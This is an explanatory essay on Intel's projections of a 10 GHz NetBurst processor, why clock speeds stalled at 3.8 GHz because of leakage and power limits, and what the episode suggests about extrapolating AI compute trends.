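# Intel's 10 GHz NetBurst projection and what it suggests for forecasts of AI compute and capability

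## What did Intel project for NetBurst, and what happened?

Intel introduced the NetBurst processor design in November 2000 with the Pentium 4, its main desktop chip. Intel built the design for high clock speeds, and between 2000 and 2002 its researchers and executives spoke of processors at 10 gigahertz and beyond. The fastest NetBurst chip, released in November 2004, ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and Intel replaced the design in July 2006. The episode is relevant to forecasts of artificial intelligence because many of them extend a quantity that has grown steadily for years, such as the computing power used to train a model. Clock speed had also grown steadily for years when Intel's researchers and executives extended it, and they knew about as much about chips as anyone did.

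### Clock speed and how designers raise it

A processor works in step with a regular electrical signal called its clock, and clock speed is the number of cycles that signal completes per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second, and a megahertz (MHz) is a thousandth of that. The 2 GHz Pentium 4, which Intel launched in August 2001 (Intel, 2001), therefore ran at two billion cycles per second. A faster clock makes a faster computer only if the processor still gets about as much done in each cycle.

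One way to raise clock speed is to shrink the transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, because smaller transistors switch faster. Manufacturers do this in steps called process generations, each named by a length. The first Pentium 4 was made on a 180 nanometre (nm) process, and 130 nm, 90 nm and 65 nm followed. In August 2002 Intel described a new generation every two years as its normal pace for more than a decade.

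The other way is to reorganise the work. A processor splits each instruction into a series of short stages, called the pipeline, and works on many instructions at once, like cars on an assembly line. The slowest stage limits the clock speed. Splitting the same work into twice as many stages leaves each with roughly half as much to do, so the clock can run up to nearly twice as fast. Intel (2000) announced NetBurst with 20 stages, double the number in its predecessor, and listed "frequency scalability well into the future" among the design's aims.

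Programs branch constantly, and the processor has to guess which instructions come next. After a wrong guess it discards the half-finished work in the pipeline, and a longer pipeline holds more of it. A NetBurst chip therefore did less work per cycle than the Pentium III before it, and needed a good part of its extra clock speed just to make up the difference.

### The earlier forecasts had been too low

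Straight-line extrapolation is forecasting by extending a past growth rate. A quantity that doubles every two years forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. The forecaster extends that line and doesn't need a theory of why the quantity grows.

Intel had also projected clock speed in 1989, when a team that included the engineer Patrick Gelsinger used twenty years of data to predict what a microprocessor would be like in 2000. They projected that it would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, wrote that Intel had "clearly underestimated" what was coming. The Pentium 4 of late 2000 had 42 million transistors, close to the projection, but ran at 1.5 GHz, about six times the 250 MHz figure.

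The 1989 clock speed projection was already too low halfway through the forecast period. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Yu, 1996) reports that the team had expected 150 MHz by 1996, when Intel was selling 200 MHz chips. Albert Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor products, thought that manufacturing had advanced about as expected but that designers had got more speed from it than anyone had allowed for. Clock speed rose about fiftyfold in the decade to 2001, and Gelsinger later attributed a factor of 13 to better manufacturing and a factor of 4 to better design. The factor of 4 from design plausibly explains most of the sixfold error.

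Yu made new forecasts of 900 MHz for 2000 and 4 GHz for 2006. A few weeks earlier, Intel's chief executive, Andrew Grove, had projected in *Keynote Transcript* (1996) that a processor in 2011 would have a billion transistors and a 10 GHz clock. He based this estimate on "past performance, existing technology and the laws of physics". The 10 GHz figure is therefore older than NetBurst. Before giving the estimate, Grove presented the 1989 team's results. The reporter for CNN Money's *Impressions from Comdex* (1996) found it refreshing that someone had delivered more than they had promised.

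Yu's projection of 4 GHz for 2006 looks very accurate today, since the Pentium 4 stopped at 3.8 GHz, but some of that accuracy is luck. His figure for 2000 was 40 percent too low. Clock speed rose well above his projection at first, then stopped rising until the projection reached the same level.

Still, anyone at Intel who checked the record in 2000 would have found that every one of these forecasts that had come due was too low. The one warning in the record was an earlier stall. By Gelsinger's account, clock speeds rose quickly at first, flattened out in the mid-1980s, and began to double about every two years only after the industry moved to a different kind of transistor circuit. The trend that people were extending in 2000 was about a decade old.

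### What Intel said, and what journalists added

The best-known projection began with a research announcement on 11 December 2000, when Intel unveiled an experimental transistor with structures 30 nm across. In the opening of the press release, which Miller (2000) reposted to a mailing list in *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*, Intel projected that within "five to 10 years" the transistor would let it build processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. That opening does not mention NetBurst. The trade press repeated the five-to-10-year range, as Bekker (2000) did in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* two days after the announcement.

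The hardware review site AnandTech made a more ambitious forecast from the same announcement. It printed a list of facts from Intel that placed the new transistors in a 70 nm process three generations ahead. Under the heading "10GHz by 2005", it then drew an analogy with P6, NetBurst's predecessor, which had started at 150 MHz in 1995 and would end at about 1.3 GHz, nearly nine times faster. AnandTech argued that NetBurst should speed up by a similar factor and so reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years. The same ratio applied to a 1.5 GHz starting point gives 13 GHz, so the forecast was a little cautious by AnandTech's own logic. The inference was reasonable enough, but it rested on a single earlier design. It also changed Intel's claim by attaching the 10 GHz to NetBurst and choosing the near end of Intel's five-to-ten-year range as the date.

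Six months later, Intel doubled its clock-speed projection. On 11 June 2001 Intel (2001) announced 20 nm transistors that would allow a billion-transistor processor "approaching 20 gigahertz" in about 2007. Robert Chau, who directed the company's transistor research, added that the pace of silicon development was "accelerating, not decelerating". That December Gerald Marcyk, director of components research, was still aiming for 20 to 25 GHz by 2007, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001). He was presenting another new transistor, which Intel (2001) had introduced the month before as a way to make chips run cooler. Intel's dates for 20 GHz varied. In February 2001, four months before the June announcement, Gelsinger had forecast 20 to 30 GHz for 2010 in a paper that also warned about power consumption.

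All of these were claims about what future transistors would permit. The first known Intel statement to tie 10 GHz to NetBurst itself came from Paul Otellini, who then ran the company's processor business, at a developer conference on 28 August 2001. In *Keynote Transcript*, Otellini (2001) said the design inside the Pentium 4 "will be able to scale to 10 gigahertz over its lifetime", but gave no year. Computerworld's *Intel previews 3.5 GHz Pentium 4* changed the phrase to "in coming years", which sounds sooner. Intel gave the claim some weight by showing a 130 nm Pentium 4 running at 3.5 GHz on stage, a day after launching its 2 GHz chip. But Otellini went straight on to say that gigahertz were necessary and "not sufficient", and spent much of the talk on other things, including a low-power notebook processor code-named Banias.

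Louis Burns, who helped run Intel's desktop business, repeated the claim on 27 February 2002. After showing a Pentium 4 at 4 GHz, he said that Intel had "positive indications to be able to take Netburst to the 10 GHz space". The quotation comes from a later AnandTech article that lists Burns's keynote as a source. Intel's press release for the day, which survives in HEXUS's *INTEL DRIVING INDUSTRY LEADING TECHNOLOGY AND INITIATIVES* (2002), covers the 4 GHz demonstration but not the 10 GHz remark. The remark was less than a firm promise, and the demonstration gave it only weak support. Shimpi (2002) noted in *Intel Developer Forum Spring 2002* that the chip needed liquid cooling and ran only a program that displayed its clock speed.

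The story that Intel promised a 10 GHz Pentium 4 by 2005 combines separate claims. Intel's researchers gave dates for processors built from future transistors, while Otellini and Burns linked 10 GHz to the NetBurst design but gave no date. AnandTech combined the two. NetBurst never reached even 5 GHz, and no 10 GHz processor was on sale by the end of December 2010, the latest date in Intel's range. The projections were therefore wrong about speed, but only one journalist's version was also wrong about the year 2005.

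In a conference call in the second half of 2002, quoted by DVHardware, Otellini said that Prescott, the 90 nm Pentium 4 due in 2003, would scale to 5 GHz and the processor after it to 6 GHz. Intel missed both figures. This forecast is less famous than the 10 GHz projection, but it is the easiest of the period to check because it was about specific products on a schedule.

### On the line until the end of 2002

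How bold was 10 GHz? The Pentium 4 started at 1.5 GHz in November 2000. Getting from there to 10 GHz takes a factor of 6.7, which is 2.74 doublings, because 2 to the power 2.74 is 6.7. At two years per doubling, the pace Gelsinger reported for the 1990s, that makes five and a half years and puts the 10 GHz chip in about May 2006. As a formula, with *t* in years from the launch:

clock speed = 1.5 GHz × 2^(*t*/2)

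The December 2000 range of five to ten years therefore required only that the existing trend continue. At the ten-year end, the doubling time could even have lengthened to more than three and a half years. The June 2001 projection of 20 GHz was a little above the trend, which gives about 15 GHz for mid-2007. Gelsinger's projection of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010 was well below the trend, which gives more than 40 GHz for that year.

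| Date | Fastest Pentium 4 (GHz) | Two-year doubling line (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| August 2001 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| January 2002 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| April 2002 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| August 2002 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| November 2002 | 3.06 | 3.0 |
| June 2003 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| November 2004 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| May 2006 | 3.8 | 10.0 |

For two years, clock speeds stayed close to the projected line. The 2.4 GHz chip introduced on 2 April 2002 was within 0.01 GHz of it (Intel, 2002), and the 2.8 GHz chip introduced that August was slightly ahead (Intel, 2002). But the 3.2 GHz chip introduced in June 2003 was about 13 percent below the line, and the 3.8 GHz chip of November 2004 was 37 percent below it. Clock speed had doubled between November 2000 and November 2002. Over the next two years it rose by a quarter, a pace at which the next doubling would have taken more than six years, and after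 that it did not rise.

A forecaster who tested the trend in late 2002 would have found no sign of trouble in the clock speeds themselves. If anything, the mood in the industry that year was that speeds would rise faster than the trend implied. On 4 February 2002, the *New York Times* published John Markoff's report from the main annual conference on chip design, *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*. Markoff (2002) wrote that chip speeds were now doubling even more often than every 18 months. The evidence was that manufacturers had shrunk a crucial part of the transistor to 90 nm, compared with the 140 nm they had forecast two years earlier, and that a component of an Intel processor had run at 10 GHz at room temperature.

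That component was real, but its speed was easy to misread because it corresponded to the parts of the Pentium 4 that do simple arithmetic, which NetBurst ran at twice the speed of the rest of the chip. As Markoff explained, the fastest Pentium 4 then ran at 2.2 GHz overall and at 4.4 GHz in those parts. The new component's 10 GHz should therefore be compared with 4.4 GHz, and a whole processor built around it in the same way would have run at about 5 GHz. The laboratory result supported Otellini's later figure for Prescott much better than it supported Burns's 10 GHz figure three weeks afterwards.

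The apparent acceleration in clock speed was probably a one-time gain from redesign on top of an unchanged trend. The Pentium 4 launched at 1.5 GHz when the Pentium III was at 1 GHz, a 50 percent jump, and much of it came from the longer pipeline. The Pentium 4 then took fourteen months to go from 1.5 to 2.2 GHz, which is equivalent to doubling every 25 months. Plotting the initial jump together with this later growth makes the trend seem to accelerate. Intel could repeat the jump only by lengthening the pipeline again.

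### Prescott, Tejas and the end of NetBurst

Intel tried to reach higher clock speeds with Prescott, which had 31 pipeline stages where earlier Pentium 4 chips had 20. Before Prescott appeared, Intel kept demonstrating how fast the older 130 nm version could run with enough cooling. *Intel Developer Forum Fall 2002* (Shimpi, 2002) described a demonstration that September in which engineers behind the stage ran one reliably at 4.1 GHz, then raised the clock speed until the machine crashed at just under 4.7 GHz. Intel's press release called 4.7 GHz a new high for processors. The following February, Intel was still talking of 4 to 5 GHz for Prescott, according to AnandTech. *Intel Developer Forum Spring 2003* (Shimpi, 2003) reported the first public mention of Prescott's replacement, Tejas, planned for 2004.

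Prescott was due in the second half of 2003 but went on sale in February 2004. It ran hot, with a large share of its power leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off, and its clock speed was barely higher than that of the chips it replaced. Intel cancelled Tejas on 7 May 2004. In July it delayed a 4 GHz Pentium 4 to early 2005, and in October it cancelled that chip too (Hachman, 2004, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*). *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips* (London, 2004) described the decision as the end of a 30-year strategy for making computers faster.

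When Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium, spokesman George Alfs said the company could make the chip but would need more resources to make it in high volume (Singer 2004, *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*). Intel had shown 4 GHz in public two and a half years earlier, but it could not sell millions of chips at that speed, at normal prices, for ordinary computers with standard fans. A demonstration with liquid cooling was weak evidence of whether it could.

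In the weeks that followed, Craig Barrett, who had succeeded Grove as chief executive, knelt before more than 6,000 technology managers at a conference in Florida and asked for forgiveness (Taipei Times, 2004). He was apologizing for a bad year in general, with five projects scrapped or delayed and far too much unsold stock, so the apology was probably not about clock speed alone. On clock speed Barrett was matter-of-fact, telling eWeek (*Intels Barrett*) that Prescott had been "the tail end of that architecture".

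In November 2004 the Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz, its final speed. Performance gains for users had also slowed sharply, though less than the clock speeds alone would suggest. On SPECint2000, a standard test of non-scientific computing, AnandTech gave scores of 560 for the 1.5 GHz chip, 1,167 for the 3.06 GHz chip and 1,666 for the 3.8 GHz chip. Performance rose 108 percent in the first two years and 43 percent in the next two, helped by larger on-chip memory and better compilers. In everyday programs such as video editors, AnandTech put the later gain at 20 to 45 percent.

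Intel now turned to dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon to share the work. Barrett presented the change as an answer to the power problem and insisted that it did not mean the end of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistor numbers that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore described in 1965. In October 2004 he told an audience that the law would hold for another ten to fifteen years (Pallatto, 2004, *Intel CEO*). By March 2005, Intel planned to have dual-core versions of almost all its product lines by the end of the year (Waters, 2005, *Intel's Barrett Gives Final Keynote as CEO*).

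Intel's December 2000 announcement was nearly right about the manufacturing process but wrong about clock speed and voltage. Intel expected to reach 10 GHz on a 70 nm process. It later made NetBurst chips at 65 nm, but they ran no faster than 3.8 GHz. Intel also assumed a supply of less than one volt, down from 1.7 volts in the first Pentium 4, but according to AnandTech, most of Prescott still ran at 1.2 to 1.4 volts.

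In July 2006, two months after the line would have reached 10 GHz, Intel replaced NetBurst with Core. Intel's engineers had developed Core from the older P6 design by way of Banias, the notebook processor that Otellini had introduced in the same speech as the 10 GHz Pentium 4.

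## Why did clock speeds stop rising?

Intel kept shrinking its transistors after 2002, but clock speeds stalled. It moved the Pentium 4 to 90 nm in 2004 and to 65 nm about two years later, close to its normal pace. In earlier generations, Intel had lowered the voltage as it shrank the transistors, which limited the heat. By 90 nm it could not lower the voltage much further, because fast transistors that run on a low voltage leak current when they should be off. With the voltage nearly fixed, raising the clock speed made the chip hotter, and the Pentium 4 was already about as hot as an ordinary desktop computer could handle.

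### What a 30 percent shrink gives

Current flows through a transistor's channel when the voltage on its gate, a control electrode, rises above the threshold voltage. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. Switching the transistor on means charging the gate to the circuit's supply voltage. The charge needed is that voltage times the gate's capacitance, which is the charge it stores per volt.

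Dennard scaling is the rule that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together, it gets faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set it out in 1974. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) works through the arithmetic for a typical process generation at Intel, where Borkar directed the circuit research laboratory. Every dimension and voltage falls by 30 percent, to 0.7 of its old value. The table shows the intermediate steps.

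| Quantity | Calculation | New value (old = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance | area ÷ insulator thickness = 0.49 ÷ 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Charge needed to switch | capacitance × voltage = 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Current | width × voltage ÷ insulator thickness = 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Delay | charge ÷ current = 0.49 ÷ 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed | 1 ÷ 0.7 | 1.43 |
| Energy per switch | capacitance × voltage² = 0.7 × 0.49 | 0.34 |
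| Power per transistor | energy × clock speed = 0.34 × 1.43 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 | 1 |

So each generation gives twice as many transistors in the same area, running 1.43 times as fast, for the same heat. The current in the table depends on the assumption, which later failed, that the threshold voltage falls by 30 percent along with the supply voltage. Both have to fall because the gap between them drives the current.

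Heat per unit of area stays constant mainly because the voltage falls with each generation. If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value, and each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, so the heat per unit of area doubles. Chipmakers accepted this for years. The supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the 700 nm generation and then fell by about 30 percent per generation, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law* (Borkar, 2003).

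### Where the other factor of 1.4 came from

Dennard scaling explains only part of the trend that Intel was extending. Borkar found that the clock speed of Intel's processors had doubled with each process generation, although shrinking the transistors should have raised it by a factor of only 1.43. That leaves a factor of about 1.4 (2 ÷ 1.43) unexplained.

Borkar traced it mainly to shorter pipeline stages. Designers had been putting fewer and fewer logic gates (small groups of transistors that each compute one elementary operation) into each clock cycle. They had also adopted faster circuits, such as "domino" logic, which cuts the delay of a logic gate by about 30 percent but uses about 50 percent more power. A designer can make that switch only once for a given circuit, and the advantage shrinks as threshold voltages fall, because domino circuits become more sensitive to electrical noise.

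The contributions of manufacturing and design to clock speed growth are hard to separate. Gelsinger credited manufacturing with a factor of 13 in the decade to 2001, but five shrinks of 30 percent, each making transistors about 1.43 times faster, would give only about 6. Manufacturers were probably shortening the transistor's gate faster than its other dimensions, which would have raised speed by more than 1.43 times per generation. By either estimate, design supplied a good part of the growth.

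Shorter stages could not supply it indefinitely, because every stage adds some overhead. The processor has to store the result of one stage before the next can use it, and it needs a safety margin because the clock signal does not reach all parts of the chip at the same instant. If an instruction takes *L* logic-gate delays of work, the pipeline has *n* stages and the overhead is *o* per stage, then

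clock period = *L*/*n* + *o*

The clock period never falls below *o*, however many stages the designer adds. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 200 and *o* is 3. A 20-stage pipeline then has a period of 13 gate delays. Running the clock 1.4 times as fast requires a period of 9.3, which takes 32 stages. A second 1.4-fold increase takes 55 stages, and a third takes 115, with less than two gate delays of useful work in each stage. A fourth would take more than 500 stages with less than half a logic gate in each, which is impossible. Prescott had 31 stages, so with these illustrative numbers, adding stages could have given Intel at most two more 1.4-fold increases.

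Raising the clock speed stops helping users before it stops being possible. Besides the extra work lost after wrong guesses, a faster clock means the processor waits more cycles for memory. *Gigascale Integration* (Borkar, 2004) assumes that memory takes 50 nanoseconds to respond, which is 50 cycles at 1 GHz and would be 500 at 10 GHz. The same slides estimate that major design steps such as deep pipelining reduce a processor's energy efficiency (instructions completed per second per watt) by about 20 percent on an unchanged manufacturing process.

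### Active power

Active power is the power a chip uses to switch its transistors. Kim, Austin and colleagues (2003), in *Leakage Current*, give the standard formula:

active power = *A* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

Here *C* is the total capacitance of the chip's circuits, *A* is the fraction of it that switches in a typical cycle, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock speed.

Dennard scaling holds power per unit of area constant only if the clock speed rises by a factor of 1.43 per generation. Intel was doubling clock speed each generation, and its chips were also getting bigger. On the trends that Borkar reported in 1999, capacitance per unit of area grew by 30 to 35 percent per generation and chip area by about 25 percent, while voltage fell by 30 percent. Active power is proportional to clock speed, total capacitance and the square of the voltage, so it was on course to rise by a factor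 of 2 × 0.49 × 1.32 × 1.25, or about 1.6, per generation. With a fixed voltage, it would have more than tripled.

The formula makes a lower voltage look like an easy way out, since halving it cuts active power to a quarter at the same clock speed. But the transistors also slow down. Kim and colleagues approximate the highest clock speed a circuit can reach as

*f* ∝ (*V* − *V*th)^1.3 / *V*

where *V*th is the threshold voltage, which they put at about 0.3 of the supply. Cutting the supply by 30 percent and leaving the threshold alone lowers the speed by about 31 percent, which cancels almost the entire gain from a shrink. To keep the speed, the manufacturer has to lower the threshold as well.

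### Why a lower threshold leaks

A transistor below its threshold is not completely off. Electrons in the silicon have a spread of thermal energies, and the threshold acts as a barrier that a few of them always have enough energy to cross. This is subthreshold leakage. The fraction of electrons that can cross falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, so

leakage current ∝ 10^(−*V*th/*S*)

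where *S* is the change in threshold that changes the leakage tenfold. In his 1999 calculation Borkar took *S* to be 80 millivolts (mV) at 30 °C and 100 mV at 100 °C.

*S* does not shrink with the transistor, because it is set by temperature. Even an ideal conventional transistor at room temperature needs about 60 mV to cut the current by a factor of ten. Dennard scaling reduces lengths and voltages by 30 percent per generation but leaves the temperature unchanged, so the threshold voltage, which was only a few multiples of *S* to begin with, becomes a smaller multiple each time. With an *S* of 100 mV, a 450 mV threshold cuts leakage by a factor of about 30,000, while a 250 mV threshold cuts it by only about 300.

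Kim and colleagues estimate that raising the threshold voltage by 100 mV cuts leakage about tenfold and makes switching only about 15 percent slower. Lowering it by the same amount therefore gives a modest gain in speed but increases leakage about tenfold. That increase is acceptable when leakage is a thousandth of the chip's power, but not when it is a fifth.

Leakage increases with temperature. With the two values of *S* above, a transistor with a 450 mV threshold leaks about 13 times as much at 100 °C as at 30 °C. Leakage also warms the chip, which increases leakage further, and Kim and colleagues warn that this loop can run out of control. Good cooling therefore reduces the heat a chip produces as well as carrying heat away, which is another reason to discount Intel's demonstrations with special cooling.

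The second source of leakage is the insulator under the gate. When this layer is thin enough, electrons pass straight through it by quantum tunnelling, and the current rises exponentially as the layer gets thinner. According to Borkar, Intel's insulator was 1.2 nm thick by the 90 nm generation, or only a few atoms. A thicker layer would stop the tunnelling, but the gate would then lose control of the channel, because the insulator has to shrink in proportion to the rest of the transistor. Kim and colleagues concluded that thickening it was not an option. The eventual remedy was a different insulating material, which came too late for NetBurst.

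### A small quantity that grew fivefold per generation

In 1999, before the Pentium 4 went on sale, Borkar estimated how fast subthreshold leakage would grow. He started from the 250 nm generation, which had a threshold voltage of 450 mV and leaked about 1 nanoampere per micron of transistor width. He assumed that with each generation the threshold voltage would fall by 15 percent, half of what ideal scaling calls for, and leakage per micron would rise fivefold.

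In the first step, the threshold falls by 15% of 450 mV, or 67.5 mV, which multiplies leakage by 4.7 if *S* is 100 mV and by 7 if it is 80 mV, roughly matching the factor of 5. Later steps are smaller in millivolts, so in a hot chip the lower threshold alone would multiply leakage by closer to 3 or 4. Borkar's constant factor of 5 was a little pessimistic about the threshold's effect, although very short transistors also leak more for other reasons.

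On a chip of fixed size, the total width of all the transistors rises by about 50 percent per generation. Leakage current per unit of width rises by a factor of 5, so the whole chip's leakage current rises by a factor of 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. Power is current times voltage, and the voltage falls to 0.7 times its previous value, so leakage power rises by a factor of 7.5 × 0.7, or about 5. After three generations, leakage power has risen by a factor of about 125, while active power, under Dennard scaling, has not changed.

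Suppose that active power is always 100 watts and leakage power starts at 0.1 watts.

| Generation | Active power (W) | Leakage power (W) | Total (W) | Leakage as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 100 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 11% |
| 4 | 100 | 62.5 | 162.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 100 | 312.5 | 412.5 | 76% |

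Total power rises by less than 3 percent over the first two generations, or about four years. It rises by a tenth in the third generation and by 44 percent in the fourth, and the fifth cannot be built. An engineer who tracked only total power would see nothing worth reporting in the first two generations, and the increase in the third would look like an ordinary engineering problem. But leakage grows at the same rate throughout, and plotting it separately on a logarithmic chart would show a straight line from the beginning.

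Leakage in real chips followed this trend for a while, then grew more slowly. *A Static Power Model for Architects* (Butts and Sohi, 2000) lists a 180 nm Pentium III running at 1.13 GHz with 5.4 watts of leakage out of a peak of 41.4, which is 13 percent of the total, or 0.15 watts for each watt of active power. If that ratio had grown fivefold per generation, leakage's share of the total would have reached 43 percent at 130 nm and 79 percent at 90 nm. It stayed lower because engineers gave up some speed to limit it. By 2003, as Kim and colleagues describe, manufacturers typically offered two kinds of transistor on one chip: fast, leaky ones for the few paths that limited the clock, and slower ones with a high threshold voltage for everything else. This approach probably suited NetBurst poorly, because its pipeline stages were short and fewer of its transistors could be slow without limiting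 the clock.

They also began lowering the voltage more slowly. Some leakage is acceptable because a lower threshold voltage, though it increases leakage, allows a lower supply voltage, which reduces active power. Rusu cites a 2002 estimate that the best split is about 70 percent active power and 30 percent leakage. Borkar thought further cuts in supply voltage made no sense once leakage was about half of total power.

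### Prescott in numbers

Prescott reached that point. *The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology* (Boggs, Baktha and colleagues, 2004) described the chip in the month it went on sale. It had 125 million transistors, three times as many as the first Pentium 4, on 112 square millimetres of silicon. Intel doubled the on-chip memory, partly because a faster processor spends more of its time waiting for data. The usual count for Prescott's pipeline is 31 stages, but AnandTech counted 39 by including the steps that decode an instruction, which the processor can usually skip.

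Intel's datasheet (2005) specified cooling for 89 or 103 watts, depending on the version, for Prescott chips of up to 3.4 GHz. AnandTech put the 3.8 GHz chip at up to 115 watts. Borkar had given about 75 watts for the previous generation's 3.2 GHz chip. If the cooling fell short, Prescott switched its clock off and on in short bursts to prevent overheating, so a higher clock speed brought little benefit in a computer that could not remove the heat.

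AnandTech reported that 35 to 50 percent of this was leakage, depending on the source. Leakage can also be estimated from Intel's datasheets, which list the maximum current both in use and with the main clocks stopped. With the clocks stopped, almost nothing switches, so nearly all of the remaining current should be leakage. Intel published both maximums for the 130 nm Pentium 4, which also reached 3.4 GHz.

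| At 3.4 GHz | 130 nm Pentium 4 | 90 nm Pentium 4 (Prescott) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage setting (V) | 1.475 to 1.55 | 1.25 to 1.40 |
| Maximum current (A) | 71.6 | 91 |
| Current with main clocks stopped (A) | 27 | 50 |
| Stopped current as share of maximum | 38% | 55% |
| Remainder (A) | 44.6 | 41 |

These shares are rough upper bounds, because the part of the chip that communicates with the rest of the computer keeps running in the stopped state and the figures describe the leakiest chips Intel would sell. For the 89-watt version of Prescott, the share is 51 percent. Together, the estimates suggest a share between a third and a half.

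Borkar showed measurements of about a thousand 180 nm chips whose clock speed varied by 30 percent and whose leakage varied by a factor of 20. The leakiest chips were all fast, so a company that wants to sell only the fastest chips has to sell many leaky ones or throw them away. This may be why Intel needed more resources to make its 4 GHz Pentium 4 in high volume.

### How much of the failure was leakage?

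On paper, the factors that had driven clock speed for a decade were still enough for 10 GHz. The fastest 130 nm Pentium 4 ran at 3.4 GHz. Two shrinks, to 90 nm and then 65 nm, should have multiplied that by 1.43 twice, and a longer pipeline by about 1.4:

3.4 GHz × 1.43 × 1.43 × 1.4 = 9.7 GHz

Intel's December 2000 projection of 10 GHz on a 70 nm process was a sensible extrapolation from past growth in clock speeds, but it didn't consider whether such a chip could be cooled. Intel carried out both process shrinks and lengthened the pipeline, but reached only 3.8 GHz.

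Leakage was a major direct cause. Between the two chips in the table, at the same clock speed, the maximum current rose by 19 amperes. The current with the clocks stopped rose by 23 amperes and the remainder fell by about 4, so on these figures leakage accounts for the whole increase. The Register's *Intel to cut Prescott leakage by 75% at 65nm* (2004) also gave leakage as the reason the 90 nm Pentium 4 used more power than its predecessor, although a smaller transistor ought to use less.

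But the active current should have fallen much further. The shrink cut capacitance to 0.7 of its previous value and the voltage fell by about 12 percent, so the old design would have needed about 27 amperes of active current on the new process, rather than 41. Most of the 14-ampere difference went to circuits that Intel added. The analyst Dean McCarron told IT World Canada before the launch that with the extra memory and instructions Intel had already "spent their power savings". In total, Prescott drew about 37 amperes more than a plain shrink would have. Leakage accounted for a little over 60 percent of the excess and added circuitry for the rest. This split understates the effect of the added circuitry, because some of the leakage came from the added transistors.

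If leakage was 35 to 50 percent of Prescott's 115 watts at 3.8 GHz, active power was 58 to 75 watts. At a fixed voltage, active power rises in proportion to clock speed, so without leakage Prescott would have reached 115 watts somewhere between 5.8 and 7.6 GHz. Running that fast would have required extra voltage, which lowers the figure, but the 5 GHz that Otellini had forecast for Prescott looks within reach. Leakage alone is probably enough to explain why Intel missed that forecast.

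At 10 GHz, Intel's Prescott chip would have used 150 to 200 watts of active power. Shrinking it to 65 nm would have reduced that to between 105 and 140 watts, but most of that range was above the 110 watts Intel had told makers of circuit boards to prepare for in 2004. Only a lower voltage would have closed the gap. Prescott ran at about 1.3 volts. At 1 volt, the 65 nm version would have used 60 to 80 watts at 10 GHz, less than Prescott did. Intel's announcement in December 2000 had assumed a supply of less than 1 volt, so its figures were consistent with one another. But the plan required transistors that switched very fast at that voltage, which means they needed a low threshold voltage, and lowering the threshold increases leakage current.

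Leakage thus added to power use in two ways: it produced heat directly, and it kept the voltage from falling as fast as it had before. A power budget counts the second effect as active power, so leakage's role is easy to miss. Borkar calculated in 2003 that active power alone would soon become prohibitive, even if the voltage kept falling by 15 percent per generation. With clock speeds rising 40 percent per generation and the amount of logic on each chip doubling, the formula gives active power growth of about 40 percent per generation. He was right, but the voltage decline he assumed was only half the old rate because of leakage.

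NetBurst's design also brought the limit closer. Borkar compared a Pentium 4 at 2.4 GHz with Banias, Intel's notebook chip, at 1.6 to 1.7 GHz. They were about equally fast on everyday, non-scientific programs, but the Pentium 4 used 60 to 70 watts and the notebook chip 22. Intel had optimised the notebook chip for low power in every respect, so the pipeline does not explain the whole threefold difference in power. Still, the comparison suggests that a large part of the Pentium 4's heat came from raising clock speed without improving performance. AnandTech also noted that AMD's Athlon 64, with 106 million transistors to Prescott's 125 million, had much less trouble with leakage, and credited an extra insulating layer in AMD's process. A different design on a different process would have reached the limit later, or at least with less difficulty.

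Wire delay was a smaller cause. As a chip shrinks, its transistors get faster, but its wires get thinner and have more resistance, so signals take about as long as before to cross the chip. Designers compensate by adding amplifiers along the wires and extra pipeline stages to give signals time to travel. AnandTech listed both among the reasons for Prescott's heat, so wire delay limited clock speeds mostly by raising power use. Borkar thought wires would not be the first limit, because a chip with limited power must have less logic and therefore shorter wires.

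The 65 nm version is the closest thing to a test of these explanations. Intel promised that the new process would cut leakage fourfold. According to Tom's Hardware's *A Sneak Peak at Intel's 65 nm Pentium 4*, the chips needed cooling for up to 86 watts at 3.0 to 3.6 GHz. Clock speed did not rise even though power fell, which could mean that leakage was not the only problem. This is weak evidence, though, because Intel had by then cancelled its faster Pentium 4 and turned to dual-core chips, so it had little reason to use the power reduction to raise clock speed.

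Power was the first limit to stop clock speeds from rising, but the other limits were close behind. In the pipeline example above, another 1.4-fold increase in clock speed after Prescott takes 55 stages. Each wrong branch prediction would then discard nearly three times as many stages of work as in the first Pentium 4.

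## Was the limit unforeseen?

Intel's engineers described the leakage problem in print in 1998 and 1999, contrary to a common account of NetBurst in which Intel had not anticipated it. In September 2001, an Intel engineer estimated leakage's share of power in the 90 nm generation about correctly. Yet Intel and the wider industry kept projecting clock speeds that were very hard to reconcile with those figures.

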